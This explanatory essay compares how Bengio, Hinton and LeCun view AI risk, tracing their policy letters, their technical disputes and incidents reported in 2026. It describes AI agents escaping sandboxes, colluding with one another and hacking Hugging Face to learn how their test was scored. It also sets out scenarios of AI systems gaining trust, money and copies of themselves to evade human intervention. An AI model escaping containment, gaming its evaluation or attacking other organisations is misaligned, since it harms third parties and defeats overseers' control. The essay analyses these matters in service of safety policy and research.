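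They describe two ways in which people could lose control of such systems. One starts with a mistake in training. The reward signal rarely captures everything the designers want, and the training data never cover every situation, so a system may end up pursuing a goal that nobody intended. It might then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention. This account already includes both of the explanations that Bengio and Hinton now give separately, one based on faulty rewards and the other on subgoals.

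People could also lose control without any such plotting. Checking an AI system's decisions takes time and money, so a company or army that keeps its human checkers may lose to a rival that gets rid of its own. Each therefore has a reason to check less, and people gradually hand over control. This argument is stronger because it relies on familiar incentives rather than a forecast of what goals machines will pursue. But by itself it shows only that people may come to depend on AI. Catastrophe would follow only if the systems then did something very harmful.

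In its best-known demand, the paper calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount it describes as "comparable" to spending on capabilities. Hinton had used the same word in his tweet. The target is hard to audit because the paper's list of safety research includes making systems behave reliably in new situations, which is also ordinary product development. A company could therefore get closer to a third by relabelling work it already does.

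Their first demands on governments concern information. They want regulators to protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and monitor the use of supercomputers. They also want regulators to give outside auditors on-site access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development.

The authors also want to shift the burden of proof to developers, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. Developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that their system stays within limits set by the government, with evidence that others can try to refute. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. The authors want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it. Until such laws exist, they want companies to make "if-then" commitments,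 which state what a company will do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

The rules would tighten automatically when AI reached set levels of capability, and relax if progress slowed. This is clever because people who expect very different futures can support the same law. But the trigger works only if somebody notices that a model has reached the level. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors warn that tests can miss this, and they recommend large safety margins. People who disagree about the danger would presumably also disagree about how large the margins should be.

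Governments have since adopted some of this programme. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law adds annual independent audits, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The sponsors of three state laws still thought the public was poorly protected, and called recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

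Outside auditing has moved more slowly than the authors wanted. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models must give external evaluators free access for testing, Fortune (2026) reported. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code requires only "appropriate" access, a term it doesn't define, and that evaluators often get limited information and little time. Even in the best assessments, auditors don't draw extensively on non-public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

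Anthropic and OpenAI have since pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. The effect will depend on the terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include full editorial control for the evaluators and no payment that depends on their findings. None of these laws and pledges sets a minimum for safety spending.

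### Letters of 2024 and 2025

Two weeks after the paper appeared in Science, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They explained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up anonymous channels for concerns, allow open criticism, and not punish employees who go public after other channels fail. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter but did not sign it, because all the signatories were insiders.

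In August the three joined the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig in supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for dangerous abilities. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They recommended it partly because it required neither licences nor permission before training a model. Three months earlier, Bengio and Hinton had urged governments in a paper to prepare to license AI systems, but only exceptionally capable future ones. The two positions are therefore compatible, though the bill they accepted as a start required much less. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

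That month Bengio, Hinton and Yao were among the scientists who appealed to governments to cooperate on AI safety. Fortune (2024) reported that their proposals included global funds for safety and verification. Better verification would remove one of Hinton's objections to a pause.

In April 2025 both signed a letter, published by Fathom (2025), supporting another California bill, SB 813. Under the bill, independent organisations accredited by the state's attorney general would write safety standards, and developers who chose to follow them would gain some legal protection. The signatories admitted that they might disagree about what other policies should follow.

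In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, Bengio, Hinton and other public figures urged governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but endorse no particular line. This made the call easier to sign, but left scientists and diplomats to define the prohibitions, which is the hardest part to negotiate.

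A month later Bengio and Hinton signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the prohibition would remain until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it.

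### The letter on AI and cybersecurity

On 13 October 2026 Bengio and Hinton signed a more technical appeal, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, which had 420 signatories. It followed incidents that summer in which AI models escaped from poorly secured test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face.

The signatories accept two explanations for these incidents. The models may have behaved unpredictably because their goals did not match what people intended, which calls for better alignment. The companies also neglected ordinary security, so they need stronger sandboxes, the closed environments in which engineers run untrusted software. A scientist could therefore sign without deciding how much each problem was to blame. LeCun, who blames engineering failures, still did not sign, according to Reuters (2026),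 in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*.

The most urgent recommendation is isolation by default. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should at first "airgap" them, or disconnect them from the internet. A great advantage is that nobody has to understand the model's goals, but isolation also stops the model from doing much of what customers pay for. Followed literally, the recommendation would take many commercial products offline, and the letter does not define how capable a model must be for the rule to apply. The signatories evidently expect some models to stay connected, because they also discuss how to limit what those models may do.

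They therefore want an international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, to standardise methods of containment and alignment that would allow models more access to the outside world. It would also record containment failures. Organisations would have to report every security incident involving one, and the reports would eventually become public. Companies now largely decide for themselves what to disclose. David Duvenaud, who formerly led a team at Anthropic, told Vennavally-Rao in September that OpenAI had not disclosed all its loss-of-control incidents.

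News reports made the proposal sound stronger than it is. Reuters wrote that the body would "enforce" standards, and *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) described it as a regulator. The letter gives the body no power to inspect or punish companies, and does not specify who would compel them to report. Even so, compulsory reporting would go beyond the voluntary White House accord that six companies had signed a month before. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger international board that would also regulate the release of models.

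### What a shared signature shows

Nearly all of this joint work is written. Hinton and Bengio have made few public appearances together without LeCun, and they usually make their case separately. In August 2026, for instance, Hinton debated AI's risks with the researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng in Las Vegas, The Current reported. The evidence that Hinton and Bengio agree closely therefore comes mostly from their joint texts, which vary greatly in strength.

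| Date | Text | Main measure | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Six-month halt to the largest training runs | 27,565 by 5 May, with Bengio but not Hinton |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | None | More than 350 |
| October 2023, May 2024 | Science paper | A third of research budgets for safety; audits, safety cases, power to halt development | 25 authors |
| June 2024 | Right to warn | Company promises to protect critics | 13 employees, 3 endorsers |
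| August 2024 | SB 1047 letter | Compulsory safety testing | 4 |
| September 2024 | Appeal to governments | Global safety and verification funds | Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others |
| April 2025 | SB 813 letter | Voluntary standards | 21 |
| September 2025 | Red lines call | Enforceable international prohibitions | More than 300 |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Conditional prohibition | More than 1,500 soon after launch |
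| October 2026 | Cybersecurity letter | Isolation by default, international standards, public record of failures | 420 |

Within six months in 2025, both men supported a voluntary scheme for California and a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither text can fully describe what they want. They seem to sign whatever they think would be an improvement, much as Hinton called the companies' own proposals for a slowdown better than nothing. When both sign something, they probably agree on the direction of policy, but they may still prefer different policies.

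The superintelligence statement is the hardest to reconcile with what Hinton said before. In 2023 he refused to sign a call for a six-month pause because China would not stop and nobody could check. A prohibition on superintelligence would face both problems and could last much longer. He could reply that it covers only one kind of AI, or that his signature expresses what should happen, not what he expects. The second reply is reasonable, but it would also have justified signing in 2023. He may have become more worried, or less concerned about whether a demand is realistic. The press release quotes more than a dozen supporters, but not Hinton.

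Russell, who also signed, says there that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That reading fits Bengio's view that advanced AI should remain under human control. It fits Hinton's view less well, because a superintelligence with maternal instincts would look after people without obeying them. Even if it worked as he hopes, it might be safe but not controllable, and the statement he signed would still prohibit it.

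## Why Yann LeCun disagrees with both

Yann LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he does not expect this to end badly. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He still held this view in October 2026, when he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

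LeCun has left Meta, though Reuters still called him "Meta's Yann LeCun" that month in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. He is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University, according to *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He therefore has a financial stake in being right about language models, much as Bengio has an interest in LawZero's approach.

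### What language models lack

LeCun thinks language models are useful but a dead end as a route to superintelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He argues first that a language model can learn to predict the next word because the number of words is finite and the model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, he says, because most of the detail in a scene is unpredictable.

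LeCun proposes discarding that detail. He compares this with the gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking individual molecules. In the design he favours, one network learns a simplified description of a scene and another learns to predict how the description will change.

Such a predictor can become what LeCun calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A machine with a good world model could try out sequences of actions internally and pick one that leads to its goal. A pure language model just produces one word after another. Some newer systems generate many answers and have a second network choose the best, but LeCun calls this a "very primitive form" of search. He adds that experts cannot write training answers for every question, so a model that seemed brilliant can give nonsensical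 answers to questions in an unfamiliar form.

His favourite evidence is how quickly people learn everyday tasks. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) noted that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one go. These examples show that current systems lack something people have, but not that a machine would need it to be dangerous.

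### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun's best-known argument, made in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), is that AI never had to evolve, so it did not acquire the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. In a later post reported by The Decoder, he said that people wrongly equate intelligence with dominance, and that the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. In his view, the urge to dominate is a separate drive, stronger in some people than in others, and nobody needs to build it into a machine.

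LeCun is right that intelligence does not by itself produce ambition, and Hinton agrees that digital systems have no evolved goals. But Hinton's argument about subgoals does not depend on machines having an instinct to dominate. People have destroyed the habitats of many animals because they wanted the land, without wishing to dominate the animals. To answer Hinton, LeCun has to show that people can stop a machine from pursuing its goals in harmful ways, as he believes they can.

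### Limits built in by design

When Hinton called for AI with maternal instincts in August 2025, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* quotes the comment, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* confirms its substance. LeCun calls his own proposal objective-driven AI. In simplified form, the machine solves this problem before it acts:

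choose the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal, provided that every guardrail holds at every predicted step

LeCun's guardrails would include submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He wants machines to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, makes bad behaviour less likely, whereas a guardrail would rule out every bad plan the machine made, whatever the user asked for.

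LeCun and Hinton both want to give machines something like the instincts that make parents protect their young. But LeCun also wants machines to submit to people, which Hinton thinks won't work. LeCun expects people to direct even AI systems that are better researchers than they are, and told Manyika that "we will still be their boss".

Bengio had already described how guardrails could fail in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He considered an AI system with a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach the goal while respecting every reading of the rule, the rule works. If it can't, it will probably find a reading that satisfies the letter of the rule but not its spirit, as a company's lawyers do with the law. Engineers can probably make the rule about kitchen knives precise enough, but empathy is much harder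 to define, and LeCun relies on it for the situations that no simple rule covers.

His own account of world models also suggests a way the guardrails could fail. They apply to predicted states, and the machine's descriptions of those states are designed to leave out detail. If a description omits the detail that makes a plan harmful, the guardrail will let the plan through.

LeCun would expect engineers to find and fix such faults as they arise. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he told reporters that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Jet engines did become extremely reliable, and the comparison explains why nobody can yet give a detailed safety plan for a machine that does not exist. But aircraft makers learned from crashes, which did only local damage. Bengio notes that governments also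 keep patching laws as companies find loopholes, and he doubts that people would get many such attempts against a superintelligence.

### Whether society can wait

If human-level AI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, rules written now may be designed for the wrong kind of machine. In 2024, Bengio agreed that new breakthroughs might be necessary and that chatbots did not reason or plan as well as people. But he thought no one could rule out that some addition to existing methods would be enough, and he suggested combining GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

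He also pointed out that laws and treaties take years, sometimes decades, to put in place, and nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. This is his better argument, because it holds even if LeCun is right about the technology, as long as LeCun might be wrong about the timing. But governments can't use it to decide what to require of a machine whose design is unknown, so it supports general measures, such as building up competent regulators, more than detailed technical standards.

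Bengio has also responded to LeCun's examples of driving and the dinner table. He wrote that an AI system would not need every human skill to be dangerous, because matching the best people at AI research would be enough. Its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies, which could then speed up progress in everything else, including robotics.

LeCun worries that caution would mean losing some of AI's benefits. He told Manyika that he was proud of automatic emergency braking, which uses a type of network he pioneered and which he credits with cutting frontal collisions in Europe by 40%. Bengio doesn't deny such benefits, but would accept getting a cure for cancer "a bit later" in exchange for better control of the risks.

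### Open models and concentrated power

LeCun thinks the danger that deserves attention now is that a few companies will control AI. In a post of 29 October 2023, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve the companies it should restrain. He added that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research, according to DailyAI. In another exchange that autumn, reported by VentureBeat, he granted that some technology leaders were sincerely worried, but he thought they had a "superiority complex" that led them to trust themselves with AI but not the public.

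Hinton mocked this position with the line "Let's open source nuclear weapons too", as Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* reported. The comparison is unfair in one way, since open models have many peaceful uses, including safety research. But it exposes a weakness in LeCun's view that good people will have better AI than bad people, because better AI does not help much when attack is easier than defence. Bengio's example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could prepare in secret and release at once, while the defenders would have to find a cure.

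Bengio shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power but doubts that open release would solve the problem. Training the most advanced models is becoming so expensive that few organisations will be able to do it, even if publishing the models lets more people use and adapt them. The developer of a published model also cannot fix every copy when someone discovers a flaw. Bengio would instead make companies accept outside interests in their governance and give trusted researchers controlled access.

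Bengio and LeCun disagree less about openness than their posts suggest. Bengio wrote in 2024 that releasing the models of the time might do more good than harm. LeCun told Manyika that researchers could publish less for safety reasons, but that secrecy slows research and lets scientists fool themselves. They still disagree about when a model becomes too dangerous to release and who should decide. Bengio wants elected governments, not chief executives, to decide.

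### The Munk Debate and other exchanges

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and LeCun debated before a sold-out hall in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio's side, and afterwards 64% did. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun's side, because under the rules the side that gains support wins. The result is weak evidence of who argued better. Von Wendt, who openly favours Bengio, writes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that the voting system apparently failed at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. Nobody outside the organisation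 knows how many people replied, and a different mix of voters could easily explain the three-point drop. At the start, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds, but few seem to have done so.

LeCun and Melanie Mitchell disagreed about a lot. By von Wendt's account, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, while Mitchell did not. LeCun compared the risk of extinction from AI to that from an asteroid. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. In 2024 Bengio cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, five million times Tegmark's figure for asteroids.

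LeCun's lower estimate requires far more confidence. In a November 2023 post covered by Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, Hinton argued that LeCun could think the risk "miniscule" only by giving great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of equally qualified experts. That is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it doesn't address LeCun's reasons, and an expert can be right against the majority, as all three men were about neural networks.

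Despite their dispute, Bengio called LeCun "my friend" on The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023 and again in his 2024 post. In 2025, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun all received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

In October 2026, results from OpenAI severely tested LeCun's doubts about current methods. The company posted papers by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI*. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve a standard logic problem. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

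These results count heavily against LeCun's claim that such systems break down on questions outside their training, at least in mathematics, because nobody could have trained a model on the answer to an open problem. The results also cast doubt on his forecast that AI will long remain a tool for scientists. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models had found the core of another refutation with no human input. LeCun can still say that people decide which problems matter, but that leaves them a smaller role than the one he described.

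A commenter on von Wendt's post recalled another of LeCun's predictions from the Munk Debate, that large language models would soon be obsolete. Three years later the industry was still betting on them, and Dina described LeCun as the one betting against it. His narrower claim about pure language models may still be right, because OpenAI has not released the model and outsiders cannot tell how much search it performs.

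The mathematical results provide little evidence about LeCun's other doubts. He noted that computers can check proofs and programs, so a system can learn from its mistakes without a person rating each answer. Computers have no such automatic check for clearing a table, and solving an open problem does not show that a machine can learn to drive in 20 hours or understand the physical world from video. A proof also provides no evidence about whether intelligent machines will seek control.

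But the results weaken his case for calm. LeCun expects safety to come from machines designed around objectives and guardrails. If systems descended from language models become very capable before anyone builds the machines he proposes, their safety will depend largely on fine-tuning, which he wants to replace.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). The evaluation group METR investigated the agents' behavior and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

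LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". There is good evidence for his criticism of the sandboxes. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers judged the attack noisy and stoppable. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly.

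This evidence also counts against LeCun's argument at the Munk Debate, which, according to von Wendt's summary, was that people would not build unsafe AI. If LeCun is right about the sandboxes, a leading company built unsafe AI after its own staff had warned it.

LeCun's statement that the agents did what they were asked is harder to accept, because nobody asked them to attack another company to find out how a test was scored. He may mean that the attack served the task they had been given, but that would make it a subgoal of the kind Hinton describes. METR's finding also fits Bengio's account of training by reward. It gives no sign that the agents wanted to dominate or survive, so it doesn't weaken LeCun's argument about instincts. Marcus (2026) reports in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* that the neuroscientist Anil Seth also concluded that testing and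 sandboxes must improve, while objecting to a popular account of the agents as "civilizations".

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* partly agrees with LeCun, since it blames poor containment as well as unpredictable models. An experiment could show how much each contributed. Researchers would put agents in a fully sealed network with a decoy exit that led only to a simulated company. They would clearly tell the agents not to leave and give them tasks they could finish inside. If the agents stayed, the result would support LeCun's explanation, because clear instructions and secure containment would have been enough. If many left anyway, and especially if they concealed it, better sandboxes would contain the models' fault but not fix it.

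The researchers could then repeat the test so that the agents gained nothing from knowing how it was scored. If the agents stopped leaving, that would suggest the reward had made them leave, as Bengio suspects. But the decoy would have to be convincing enough that the agents did not recognise the test.
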